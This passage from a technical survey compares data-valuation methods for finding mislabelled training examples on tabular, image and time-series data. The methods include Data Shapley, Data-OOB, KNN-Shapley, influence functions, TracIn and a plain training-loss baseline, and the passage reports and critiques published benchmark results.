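Inspecting the examples with the lowest Data Shapley values first found the flipped labels sooner than leave-one-out (LOO) or random order did in all three experiments. LOO performed about as well as random order for naive Bayes and the convolutional network. The paper plots the recovery curves but doesn't give percentages.

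Wu and colleagues later repeated the three settings. On Fashion-MNIST, again with 10% of the labels flipped, KNN-Shapley found the errors fastest, although it is the quickest method to run and never trains the network whose data it scores. Truncated Monte Carlo and G-Shapley also beat LOO.

These tests show that Data Shapley is better than LOO on accuracy, a weak baseline for the reasons the four points illustrate. Neither paper compares Data Shapley with ranking by training loss.

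In two of the three 2019 tests, the experimenters also had as many validation labels as training labels, and they flipped only the training labels. Someone with 1,000 trustworthy labels could train a model on those and look for training examples where its predictions contradict the recorded label. This would require fitting only one model, and none of the labels used to fit it would be wrong. Until someone runs that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the success comes from the Shapley calculation and how much from the clean labels.

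Correctly labelled examples can also have low values. When Ghorbani and Zou added visual noise to 10% of a set of dog and fish photographs, the values of the noisy photographs fell, although their labels were still correct. In the health-centre data, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis were of similar ages. The diagnoses in the Nottingham records may all have been correct.

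### Can Data Shapley select data no better than chance?

People also use Data Shapley to choose training data by keeping the examples with the highest values. Results have been inconsistent, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They prove that if the utility can be any function, no rule based only on Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing which of two subsets has the higher utility.

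This is because the values discard most of the information about the subsets' utilities. With three examples, there are seven non-empty subsets, each with its own utility, but only three Shapley values. Wang and colleagues give two cases that the values can't distinguish, because every example has the value 1/3 in both. In the first, the model learns a different third of the task from each example, so every pair has a utility of 2/3. In the second, examples 1 and 2 are duplicates, so the model learns the same two-thirds of the task from either, and it learns the rest from example 3. The pair {1, 3} now has a utility of 1, while {1, 2} still has 2/3.

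Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, report the same weakness in practice. The highest-valued examples may be near-duplicates or all come from one class, leaving much of the task uncovered. In some of their experiments on data without added errors, choosing examples by Data Shapley worked worse than choosing them at random. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value for each validation example and gives less credit for helping with validation examples that the chosen data already covers. It did better than plain Data Shapley throughout their experiments.

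Label checking is a different problem, because the inspector wants to know which individual examples are wrong rather than which examples work well together. Wang and colleagues prove that if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set, then no bad example has a higher Shapley value than a clean one.

The result follows from comparing two examples directly. The difference between the values of a clean example j and a bad example i is a weighted average of

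V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S ∪ {i})

over all the subsets S that contain neither. If none of these differences is negative, their average can't be negative either. The four points satisfy the condition. Comparing the point at −1 with the flipped point, the differences are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.583, exactly the gap between 0.208 and −0.375.

When Tian and colleagues added label noise to film reviews and to a dataset of paraphrases, Data Shapley became better at selecting data as the noise increased. They suggest that corrupted examples make the model worse on nearly every validation example, so a single number is enough to describe each one. This helps explain Data Shapley's inconsistent record, because many of its successes came from datasets to which researchers had added errors.

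Real tables can break this demanding condition, though. In the rows that George and colleagues describe, 99% of cases with the same features belong to one class and 1% to the other. A correct row from the 1% pushes the model in the same direction as a wrong label would, so replacing an error elsewhere in the table with that row may well lower the accuracy. Its value can fall below that of a harmless error, and the inspector will then spend time on a correct row. Duplicates cause a milder problem, because identical rows share the credit for the accuracy they add. Ten copies of a useful row may each score close to zero, near the errors that do little harm.

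In both cases, an inspector loses only a little time. But someone who keeps the top half of the ranking without inspecting any examples is selecting data in the way Wang and colleagues warn about.

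## Results on synthetic and tabular data

Koh and Liang, Yeh and colleagues, and Ghorbani and Zou each tested their own method on different data. Later benchmarks test more methods on the same tabular datasets, but each either leaves out influence functions or representer points or replaces them with adapted versions. Anyone comparing the three original methods on tabular data therefore has to combine results from different models, noise rates and measures.

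### The OpenDataVal benchmark

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues tested eleven scores on six two-class tabular datasets. Two of these, fried and 2dplanes, are synthetic, meaning that a formula with random noise generates their rows.

| Table | Rows | Features | Share of rows in the smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|
| electricity | 38,474 | 6 | 50% |
| fried | 40,768 | 10 | 50% |
| 2dplanes | 40,768 | 10 | 50% |
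| pol | 15,000 | 48 | 34% |
| MiniBooNE | 72,998 | 50 | 50% |
| nomao | 34,465 | 89 | 29% |

Each experiment used 1,000 training rows and 100 validation rows from one table, with 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training labels flipped at random. Scores that depend on the user's model were computed with logistic regression. The scores were split into two clusters with k-means, and the examples in the cluster with worse scores were flagged as mislabelled. F1 measured how well the flagged examples matched the flipped ones. Each experiment was run 50 times.

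Data-OOB, which scores each row using models that did not train on it, did best on most tables and at most noise rates. Data Shapley, KNN-Shapley, Beta Shapley and DVRL also beat random scores. DVRL uses reinforcement learning to weight the training rows so that a model trained on them is accurate on the validation set. The other six scores did about as well as random ones: leave-one-out (LOO), Data Banzhaf, a score named InfluenceFunction, AME, LAVA and volume-based Shapley, which ignores the labels.

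On MiniBooNE with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random scores got 0.29. If each method had flagged 250 rows, an F1 of 0.65 would mean it had caught 146 of the 200 errors, and 0.53 would mean 119. A random 250 rows would contain about 50 errors.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with a decision tree and a support vector machine on 2dplanes, pol and fried, and Data-OOB again performed best by a wide margin. They did not run representer points or the training-loss baseline on any tabular dataset.

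### How Data-OOB works

Data-OOB is named after the out-of-bag estimate in statistics. It draws 1,000 rows at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 training rows and fits a model to them. Some rows are drawn more than once, and about 37% aren't drawn at all. It repeats this process 1,000 times, so each row has about 370 models that never trained on it. A row's score is the share of those models that predict its recorded label, so the rows with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

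In the four-point dataset, any sample without the flipped point contains only correct points, so every model fitted to such a sample predicts +1 at x = 2. The flipped point's recorded label is −1, so it scores 0. The correct points score between 0.59 and 0.63 rather than 1 because some samples contain the flipped point often enough to reverse the slope.

Data-OOB needs no validation set. It also gets more information from each fit than Data Shapley does, because each model directly tests the labels of about 370 rows, while a Data Shapley fit only shows how much adding one row changed accuracy on other rows.

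Data-OOB is closer to the training-loss baseline than to any of the three original methods, because both measure how far a model's prediction is from the recorded label. Data-OOB has the advantage of scoring each example with models that weren't trained on it, so they can't have memorised its label. But a logistic regression with 10 features and 1,000 rows can't memorise much, so the training loss might have done nearly as well on fried or 2dplanes.

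The highest Data-OOB scores are much less useful than the lowest. When Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring rows first, accuracy often fell less than when they removed random rows. Nearly every model trained without those rows still predicts their labels correctly, so removing them does little damage. This doesn't affect the search for wrong labels, which starts with the lowest scores and never reaches the highest.

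### The score named InfluenceFunction

OpenDataVal's InfluenceFunction is not Koh and Liang's score. It uses no gradients and no Hessian, and follows a method that Feldman and Zhang published in 2020. The benchmark trains 1,000 models, each on a random 700 of the 1,000 rows, and gives row i the score

(average V(S) over subsets with i) − (average V(S) over subsets without i),

where V is validation accuracy. A clearer name for this is subsampled influence.

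Subsampled influence estimates how much a row helps the model on the validation set, whereas self-influence measures a row's effect on its own loss. The benchmark's poor result for InfluenceFunction is therefore weak evidence of how well self-influence would have done. Self-influence, the original score, would have been easy to include, since for MiniBooNE's 50 features it requires fitting one logistic regression and inverting a 51-by-51 matrix.

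Subsampled influence has more in common with Data Shapley. Both average a row's effect on utility over subsets, but subsampled influence uses subsets of only one size, while Data Shapley covers every size. Data Banzhaf averages a row's marginal contribution over all subsets, weighting each subset equally. Most subsets of a large table contain about half the rows, so in practice Data Banzhaf measures contributions to training sets of about that size.

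Beta Shapley has two settings, α and β, that control the weight of each size. The weight for joining s of the other n − 1 rows is

C(n−1, s) × B(s + β, n − 1 − s + α) / B(α, β),

where C counts the subsets of that size and B is the beta function. Setting α and β to 1 gives every size the weight 1/n, which is Data Shapley. Jiang and colleagues used α = 4 and β = 1. For the four points, this gives weights of 0.571, 0.286, 0.114 and 0.029 for joining 0, 1, 2 and 3 others.

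With the same accuracy utility as before, and subsets of two points for subsampled influence, the scores for the four points are:

| x | Beta Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Subsampled influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.324 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 2 (flipped) | −0.543 | −0.438 | −0.833 |

All three put the flipped point last by a wide margin, so nothing in their definitions stops them from finding errors. On a table of 1,000 rows, however, they measure very different things:

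| Score | Subset sizes it uses, out of 1,000 rows | Result in OpenDataVal |
|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley | Mostly small, about 200 on average | Above chance |
| Data Shapley | All sizes equally | Above chance |
| Data Banzhaf | Nearly all between 450 and 550 | Near chance |
| Subsampled influence | 700 | Near chance |
| LOO | 999 | Near chance |

Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which include small subsets, beat chance, while Data Banzhaf and subsampled influence did not. This fits Kwon and Zou's finding that flipped and correct examples differ most in their contributions to small training sets. But the first two methods also used more computation, with at least 300 random orders of many fits each, compared with 1,000 fits in total for the other two. AME also samples subsets of many sizes, yet it did no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because it gives many rows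 a score of exactly zero.

### What 100 validation rows can measure

With 100 validation rows, accuracy can change only in steps of one percentage point, so most LOO values are exactly zero and k-means has little to separate.

Averaging over many models smooths out the steps but leaves sampling noise. In subsampled influence, about 700 models are trained with a given row and 300 without it. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If accuracy rises by 30 points as the training set grows from nothing to 1,000 rows, the average row adds 0.03 points. It adds less than that to a set of 700, because most of the rise comes early, so the noise would be more than twice as large as a typical effect.

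KNN-Shapley avoids both problems, because its utility changes in much smaller steps and its exact formula involves no sampling.

Data Shapley beat chance even though it relies on accuracy and on sampling. It may have helped that OpenDataVal stops adding rows in a random order once ten additions have left the accuracy unchanged. With only 100 validation rows, this probably happens early in many orders. If so, most of the measured contributions come from small subsets, whatever weights the formula assigns, which would also make Data Shapley and Beta Shapley nearly the same score in this benchmark.

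The near-chance scores may still contain some information that the two-way split does not show. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on a growing set of the lowest-scoring rows and tracked their accuracy. With subsampled influence, these models were generally less accurate than models trained on random rows, as one would expect if the low-scoring rows included more errors. This is only indirect evidence, because correctly labelled rows can also make a poor training set.

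Jiang and colleagues measured how long each score took to compute on 2dplanes, electricity and MiniBooNE, as well as on text and image data. KNN-Shapley and LAVA were the fastest because neither trains the user's model. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were the slowest. Most of the others took similar times because they all trained 1,000 models. Data-OOB had the highest F1 of this group, and on the tabular datasets it was faster than Data Shapley and found more errors.

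### The same tables with a neural network

*LossVal* (Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) reran the experiments on OpenDataVal's six tabular classification datasets with a small neural network instead of logistic regression. It repeated each experiment 15 times and averaged F1 over the datasets and the four noise rates.

| Score | Average F1 for flipped labels |
|---|---|
| LossVal, 30 passes through the data | 0.544 |
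| LossVal, 5 passes | 0.445 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.355 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 |
| DVRL | 0.226 |
| Data Shapley | 0.212 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.212 |
| Subsampled influence | 0.184 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.184 |
| LOO | 0.173 |

Wibiral and colleagues don't report results for random scores, but we can estimate them. If they kept OpenDataVal's k-means rule, random scores that split each table in half would average 0.19 over the four noise rates, and flagging every row would average 0.22. Data Shapley's 0.212 is therefore no better than chance, and Data-OOB is only slightly above chance.

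This is probably because the networks were poorly trained. Each one trained for only five passes, on 1,000 rows or fewer, and scores based on a model that has learned little can't separate wrong labels from right ones. KNN-Shapley, which doesn't use the network, performed much better. Wibiral and colleagues also mention that Data-OOB did better when they switched it back to logistic regression.

Their own method, LossVal, gives each training row an adjustable weight and learns the weights together with the network. Training minimizes the product of the weighted training loss and the squared distance between the features of the weighted training rows and those of the validation rows. The rows that end up with the smallest weights are the most suspicious.

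The distance contributes nothing to finding wrong labels. When Wibiral and colleagues removed it and kept only the weighted loss, F1 was 0.546, against 0.544 for the full method. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to a row's weight is that row's loss, so each step of plain gradient descent lowers the weight in proportion to the loss. The final weights would then rank the rows by their loss summed over training. Wibiral and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so their weights don't match this ranking exactly.

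This makes the result the closest thing to a test of the training-loss baseline on OpenDataVal's tables. A score built almost entirely from training losses, with no validation data, had more than twice the F1 of Data Shapley. The comparison with 30 passes favours LossVal because the other methods' networks were trained for only five, but LossVal was also well ahead with five passes.

Wibiral and colleagues also tried six tabular datasets with numerical labels, but the results are hard to interpret. Seven methods, including Data Shapley, Data-OOB and LOO, all had an F1 of exactly 0.002. Random scores would normally do far better, so the cut-off or some other part of the set-up is a more likely cause than the methods themselves.

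### Using the clean labels directly

*KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on the clean validation labels. Its score for each training example combines a term for unusual features with the distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the example's recorded label. With two classes, this distance is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label, so it ranks examples in the same order as the classifier's loss.

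The KAIROS experiments used OpenDataVal with two image and two text datasets, 300 clean validation examples and, in most cases, 10,000 training examples. Four tests used wrong labels on 20% of the examples, and four others used corrupted features. KAIROS came first in six of the eight tests and second in the other two, against KNN-Shapley, Data-OOB, DVRL and LAVA. It took about as long to run as KNN-Shapley and about a hundredth as long as Data-OOB.

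This suggests that a few hundred clean labels are valuable even without a Shapley calculation. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't test Data Shapley or any tabular datasets, so the comparison that would settle this for tabular data is still missing.

### Nearest-neighbour scores on ten tables

The score named InfluenceFunction was near chance in OpenDataVal, but it came close to the top in a later study, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the training labels in ten tabular and two image datasets and compared twelve scores.

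Several of these methods compute Shapley or Banzhaf values for a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 5, but measure utility differently. Ordinary KNN-Shapley uses a soft-label utility, which is the share of neighbours with the right label. A hard-label utility is 1 if the neighbours' majority vote is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the F1 score on each of the ten tabular datasets, and their average in the last row.

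| Table | KNN-Shapley (soft) | Influence | Beta Shapley | Shapley (hard) | Banzhaf (hard) | LOO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| apsfail | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| click | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| cpu | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| creditcard | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
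| fraud | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| phoneme | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| pol | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| vehicle | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| wind | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

KNN-Shapley and the influence score have the highest averages. All the scores do badly on click and creditcard, and no score is best everywhere.

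It is unclear which influence score Zhang and colleagues tested. They call it a gradient-based approximation of LOO and cite Koh and Liang, but their code comes from OpenDataVal, whose 2023 paper defines the score as subsampled influence. The software may have changed since then, which would explain why the score did so much better here. The larger validation sets, 5% of the raw data by default, could also explain it. Until someone checks the code, this result can't count as evidence for Koh and Liang's Hessian-based score.

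The test was also very small. Precision is half of recall for every score and dataset, so the method must have flagged twice as many rows as there were errors. The published fractions fit 11 errors and 22 flagged rows per run, averaged over two runs, although the text describes five runs and a flagged share equal to the noise rate. If so, even a perfect ranking would have an F1 of 0.67, and finding one more error in each run would raise F1 by 0.06, which is more than the gap between KNN-Shapley and the influence score. Zhang and colleagues also report AUC, but random scores get about 0.06 instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so those figures must measure something else.

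The difference between soft and hard labels is easier to trust because it has a clear explanation. A wrong label among many correct neighbours rarely changes a majority vote, so its value stays near zero under the hard-label utility. Under the soft-label utility, its value falls because it lowers the share of correct neighbours whenever it is among the nearest five.

Correcting a label error may not improve the model if the error was harmless. Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest-valued rows and measured accuracy as they went. With KNN-Shapley, accuracy often stayed the same for the first few flips, although many of those rows were mislabelled. With the hard-label scores, it rose considerably. Part of that rise may be artificial, since they appear to have used the same test rows to compute the values and to measure accuracy. Some of the flipped rows also had correct labels,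 which an inspector would have left alone.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees are among the most accurate models for tabular data. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) adapted influence methods to these models and included the training-loss baseline in its label-checking test.

A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Each tree sorts the rows into groups called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. The tree adds the same number to the prediction for every row in a leaf. With squared error and no penalty, that number is the average residual in the leaf, multiplied by a learning rate.

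Removing a training row can change a tree's splits as well as its leaf values. For example, the tree might split on age instead of income, and no derivative describes such a jump. All the tree-specific methods therefore assume that the splits stay fixed and only the leaf values change.

Suppose a leaf has ten rows whose residuals add up to 2, and the learning rate is 1. The leaf's value is 0.2. If we remove a row with a residual of −0.7, the remaining nine add up to 2.7 and the value becomes 0.3. LeafRefit recomputes the leaf values exactly in this way. LeafInfluence, the tree version of influence functions, estimates the new value from the derivative of the leaf value with respect to the row's weight, which gives 0.29.

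A change in one tree also alters the residuals that the next tree fits, for every row in the affected leaf. LeafInfluence tracks these effects through the whole model, which takes a very long time. A faster version, LeafInfSP, tracks them only for the training row being evaluated. BoostIn, which Brophy and colleagues adapted from the TracIn method of Pruthi and colleagues, ignores these effects. For each tree in which a training row and a validation row share a leaf, BoostIn estimates how the training row changes the validation row's loss, then adds up the estimates.

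TREX is the tree version of representer points. It describes each row by the leaves it falls into, then fits a linear model with an L2 penalty, which gives every training row a representer weight. To score a training row, TREX subtracts the row's contribution from a validation prediction and measures the change in loss. This score depends on similarity to the validation rows, so unlike the original representer weight, it doesn't simply rank rows by training loss.

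Brophy and colleagues used subsampled influence as a simplified version of Data Shapley instead of running Data Shapley itself. They trained 4,000 models, each on 70% of the rows, and measured performance by loss instead of accuracy.

Their 22 tables include 13 with two classes, one with several classes and eight with numerical labels. They trained four kinds of boosted trees: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and the scikit-learn version. They then corrupted 40% of the training labels, replacing numerical labels with random values between the lowest and highest in the table. They scored each training row by its total influence on a validation set, which was 10% of the test rows with their original labels. A simulated inspector checked between 5% and 30% of the training rows, starting with the most harmful. When 30% of the rows are checked, a perfect ranking finds 75% of the errors and a random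 order finds 30% on average.

BoostIn and LeafInfSP had the best average ranks, slightly ahead of the training-loss baseline, and the three found similar numbers of errors. Brophy and colleagues report that TREX, subsampled influence and the full LeafInfluence had no advantage over the baseline. The baseline used no validation labels, while the other methods had clean ones. But accuracy after correction and retraining tended to rise most with TREX and a simpler method based only on tree similarity, so these two may have found more of the errors that affected predictions.

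All the methods beat random order, including LOO and subsampled influence, which were near chance in OpenDataVal. This supports the idea that those two scores did poorly there because they used accuracy, which changes in steps, rather than loss, which changes smoothly. However, the models and noise rates also differ, and could also explain the improvement.

LOO still did poorly overall, which Brophy and colleagues traced to the trees' changing questions. In a separate test, they removed the training rows that LOO ranked as most helpful to a given prediction. Removing LOO's top row raised the loss more than removing any other method's top row. But removing LOO's top two rows raised the loss less, on average, than removing only the first. Each LOO value includes the effect of a rearrangement of the trees, and that effect can disappear when another row is also removed. Methods that assume fixed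 trees leave out these rearrangements and choose groups of rows better.

They are also much faster, apart from LeafRefit and LeafInfluence. These are the times to score every training row for one target row, including preparation:

| Table (rows) | BoostIn | TREX | LOO | Subsampled influence | LeafInfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1,000) | 0.03 s | 0.4 s | 21 s | 101 s | 48 s |
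| Spambase (4,601) | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 51 min | 45 min | 1.8 h |
| Surgical (14,635) | 0.5 s | 1.7 s | 69 min | 20 min | 9.3 h |

LeafInfluence took longer than retraining the model once for every row, which is the work it was designed to avoid. Anyone checking labels with boosted trees can rule it out on these figures. BoostIn is fast enough to try, but using the training loss is simpler and found almost as many errors.

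### Who compared what

Three earlier tests also used tabular data or word counts from emails. Even counting those, no study listed here applies Hessian-based self-influence, the original representer weights and Data Shapley to the same data.

| Study | Scores compared | Data and model | Result for flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Self-influence, training loss, random | Enron emails, logistic regression, 10% flipped | Self-influence first, then training loss |
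| Ghorbani and Zou | Data Shapley, LOO, random | Spam emails, naive Bayes, 20% flipped | Data Shapley first, LOO near random |
| Sui and colleagues | RPS-LJE, influence functions | German Credit, XGBoost, 30% flipped | RPS-LJE slightly ahead |
| Brophy and colleagues | Tree versions of influence functions, representer points and TracIn, with subsampled influence, LOO and training loss | 22 tables, boosted trees, 40% corrupted | BoostIn and LeafInfSP slightly ahead of training loss |
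| Jiang and colleagues | Data Shapley, KNN-Shapley, Data-OOB, subsampled influence, LOO and six others | Six tables, mainly logistic regression, 5% to 20% flipped | Data-OOB first, Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley above chance, subsampled influence and LOO near chance |
| Wibiral and colleagues | LossVal and ten of the scores in OpenDataVal | The same six tables, small neural network, 5% to 20% flipped | LossVal first, then KNN-Shapley, with Data Shapley near chance |
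| Zhang and colleagues | KNN-Shapley, hard-label Shapley and Banzhaf values, Beta Shapley, an unclear influence score, LOO | Ten tables and two image datasets, 5% flipped | KNN-Shapley and the influence score highest on average |

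## Results on images and neural networks

Two studies from 2020, one on images and one on time series, compare Hessian-based influence functions with the original representer weights, a comparison missing from the tabular studies. A later image experiment compares influence functions with Data Shapley. All three use neural networks, which can memorise wrong labels and vary from one training run to the next. Both problems are small for a logistic regression on a table with few columns, so only some of the results apply there.

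### TracIn

TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed, follows the loss through training. When gradient descent takes a step of size η on training example z, the loss on another example v falls by roughly η∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(v, θ). Adding up these products over every step that used z estimates how much z reduced the loss on v. Keeping the parameters from every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

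TracIn(z, v) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(v, θₜ).

The formula has no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has converged. For self-influence, v is z, so each product is the squared length of the gradient. In the last layer, that equals the squared length of the residual vector times the squared length of the features. TracIn self-influence is therefore close to a running total of squared residuals, and an example that the network fits only late in training keeps a high score.

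Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of finding mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels changed to the most plausible wrong class. They ranked the images by self-influence under TracIn, by self-influence under influence functions, and by the absolute size of the representer weight. All three scores used only the last layer of the network, a 56-layer ResNet.

TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, and the other two methods found less than 50%. In a training set of 50,000 images with 5,000 wrong labels, someone who checked the first 10,000 images in the ranking would have found over 4,000 errors with TracIn and fewer than 2,500 with either of the other methods. Correcting the errors that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found.

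By the end of training, this network had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, so its residuals on them were tiny. Influence functions and representer weights used only the finished network, whereas TracIn used nine checkpoints, starting at the 30th pass through the data. Much of TracIn's lead probably comes from using earlier checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues didn't test the training loss, either at the end of training or averaged over the nine checkpoints. The representer ranking is a fair stand-in for the final loss, because the two give the same order when the last layer is fitted to the labels, so the final loss would probably have done badly too. The averaged loss might have matched TracIn.

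The choice of checkpoints affects which mislabelled examples rank highest. Scores from the 30th checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while scores from the 150th put more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy.

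TracIn also came first on MNIST, where the network was small enough for the calculation to include all its parameters, although the paper shows this only in a plot. Memorisation may not explain this result. About 10% of the training labels were wrong, and the network's training accuracy was about 90%, as expected if it had fitted all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. But its test accuracy was also about 90%, which is low for such a network.

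### Later checks on TracIn

TracIn's lead has been much smaller in some later tests and absent in others. *f-INE* (2025) presents a method for estimating influence when training is random, and reports a test of it on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random. The method's recall was about equal to TracIn's and on average 3.83% better than that of influence functions, so TracIn was only slightly ahead of influence functions.

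Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used the benchmark in their software library, *dattri*, to compare influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK. TRAK approximates a network by a linear model built on randomly compressed gradients. For logistic regression on 5,000 MNIST images, all four methods did much better than chance, and some had an AUC close to 1. With a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, only TRAK beat chance. TracIn failed on the dataset where Pruthi and colleagues had reported its largest success, although the network was different and the training set was a tenth of the size. Deng and colleagues don't explain the failure.

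Their figures are also optimistic, because they are each method's best results over a range of settings. Someone with a real dataset can't pick settings this way without already knowing which labels are wrong.

Grad-Cos, one of the methods in the benchmark, cannot find mislabelled examples by self-influence. It divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths, so every example scores exactly 1 against itself and the whole training set ties. Without a Hessian, self-influence depends only on the length of the gradient, which Grad-Cos removes.

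The logistic regression result is the most relevant to tabular data. If the model can't memorise its training labels, the choice among these scores should matter much less than it did on CIFAR-10. The boosted-tree results are consistent with this, since BoostIn, the tree version of TracIn, did only slightly better than the training loss.

### Does either method beat the training loss?

In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) compared influence functions and representer points with the plain training loss. They used convolutional networks on three time-series datasets: synthetic signals with or without an anomaly (45,000 training examples), pen movements for 20 written characters (1,383), and FordB, a two-class dataset (2,520).

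They sorted the influence scores from the lowest, from the highest and by absolute size, each over all classes together and class by class, which gives six rankings. The table gives the share of flipped labels found when the inspector checks as many examples as there are errors. It shows the best of the six influence rankings and the better of the two representer rankings, which favours both methods. A random order would find about 10% or 25% of the flipped labels, depending on the error rate.

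| Data | Labels flipped | Training loss | Influence functions | Representer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 10% | 94% | 84% | 12% |
| Anomalies | 25% | 97% | 90% | 25% |
| Characters | 10% | 88% | 81% | 38% |
| Characters | 25% | 95% | 71% | 27% |
| FordB | 10% | 71% | 46% | 9% |
| FordB | 25% | 75% | 58% | 23% |

Training loss beat influence in every comparison, even though the influence column reports the best of six rankings, chosen after the results were known. The best ranking differed between datasets, so anyone choosing one in advance could have found far fewer errors. On the anomaly data with 10% of labels flipped, sorting in the wrong direction found only 12% to 14% of the errors.

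None of the six appears to be self-influence, which always has the same sign and so can't separate helpful examples from harmful ones. The result therefore doesn't contradict Koh and Liang's Enron test, where self-influence beat the loss. But it is evidence against using influence on other examples' loss when the only goal is to find as many errors as possible.

The results for representer points are harder to believe. Weights from a fit to the labels should rank the examples much as training loss does, so a gap of 94% to 12% shouldn't arise unless the refit changed the predictions drastically. Mercier and colleagues sorted by signed value, from the lowest and from the highest, instead of by absolute value, which can explain only part of the gap. If the signed weights all referred to one class, the errors would gather at both ends of the ranking and each order would find about half of them,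 but both orders found around 10%.

More likely, they refitted the last layer to the network's own outputs, which gives weights that don't contain the recorded label. This fits their description of a solver that works on the network's outputs before the softmax. If so, the column measures the wrong version of the method, and the training-loss column is a better guide to how the right version would perform.

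Ranking by loss failed in one case, on the two-class anomaly data with half the labels flipped. At that noise level the labels carry no information about the class, and the network happened to learn the two classes the wrong way round, so it was 17% accurate. Checking half the data in order of loss found 17% of the errors, while two of the influence rankings found 83%. Influence on held-out examples could still work here if their labels were correct, because those labels would show which class is which. With 20 classes, the correct label is still the most common at 50% noise, and on the character data the loss found 96% of the errors.

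Adding the normalised scores together helped only slightly. At 10% noise, the best combination raised recovery on the character data from 87.7% to 89.9%, finding three more of the 138 mislabelled examples.

Like a regularised tabular model, these networks evidently hadn't memorised most of the wrong labels. Training loss should therefore also work well for such a model. Its advantage over the other methods may not be as large, however, because rare feature values make leverage more informative in some tables, as they did in the Enron emails.

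*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) scores each training image by its average influence on the loss of the test images that the model misclassifies. Images with flipped labels tended to score higher than correctly labelled ones on both MNIST and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Like other scores based on held-out examples, this one depends on those examples being labelled correctly.

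### Data Shapley and influence functions on 1,000 images

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, compared Data Shapley and influence functions on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had random label noise. They used an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison also included their own method, data value embedding, which estimates the effect of removing one example from the specific training step that used it, and datamodels, which predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its training subset.

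The table gives the average AUC over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Retrains 1,000 times | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | No | 0.760 ± 0.018 |
| Data value embedding | No | 0.667 ± 0.031 |
| Influence functions | No | 0.654 ± 0.054 |
| Data Shapley | Yes | 0.582 ± 0.029 |
| Subsampled influence | Yes | 0.552 ± 0.017 |
| Datamodels | Yes | 0.520 ± 0.008 |
| TRAK | No | 0.511 ± 0.012 |

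Influence functions beat Data Shapley, and KNN-Shapley beat both by a wide margin. The difference between influence functions and data value embedding was much smaller than the noise. TRAK was near chance here, probably because it usually needs several networks and was run with only one, though it was the only method above chance on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Deng and colleagues.

The budget of 1,000 trainings was very small for Data Shapley. Without truncation, it covers only one random order of 1,000 images, so each image's value would be based on a single marginal contribution. OpenDataVal used at least 300 orders. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the retraining methods to this kind of sampling error and to the randomness of training itself.

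### How training randomness hides an example's value

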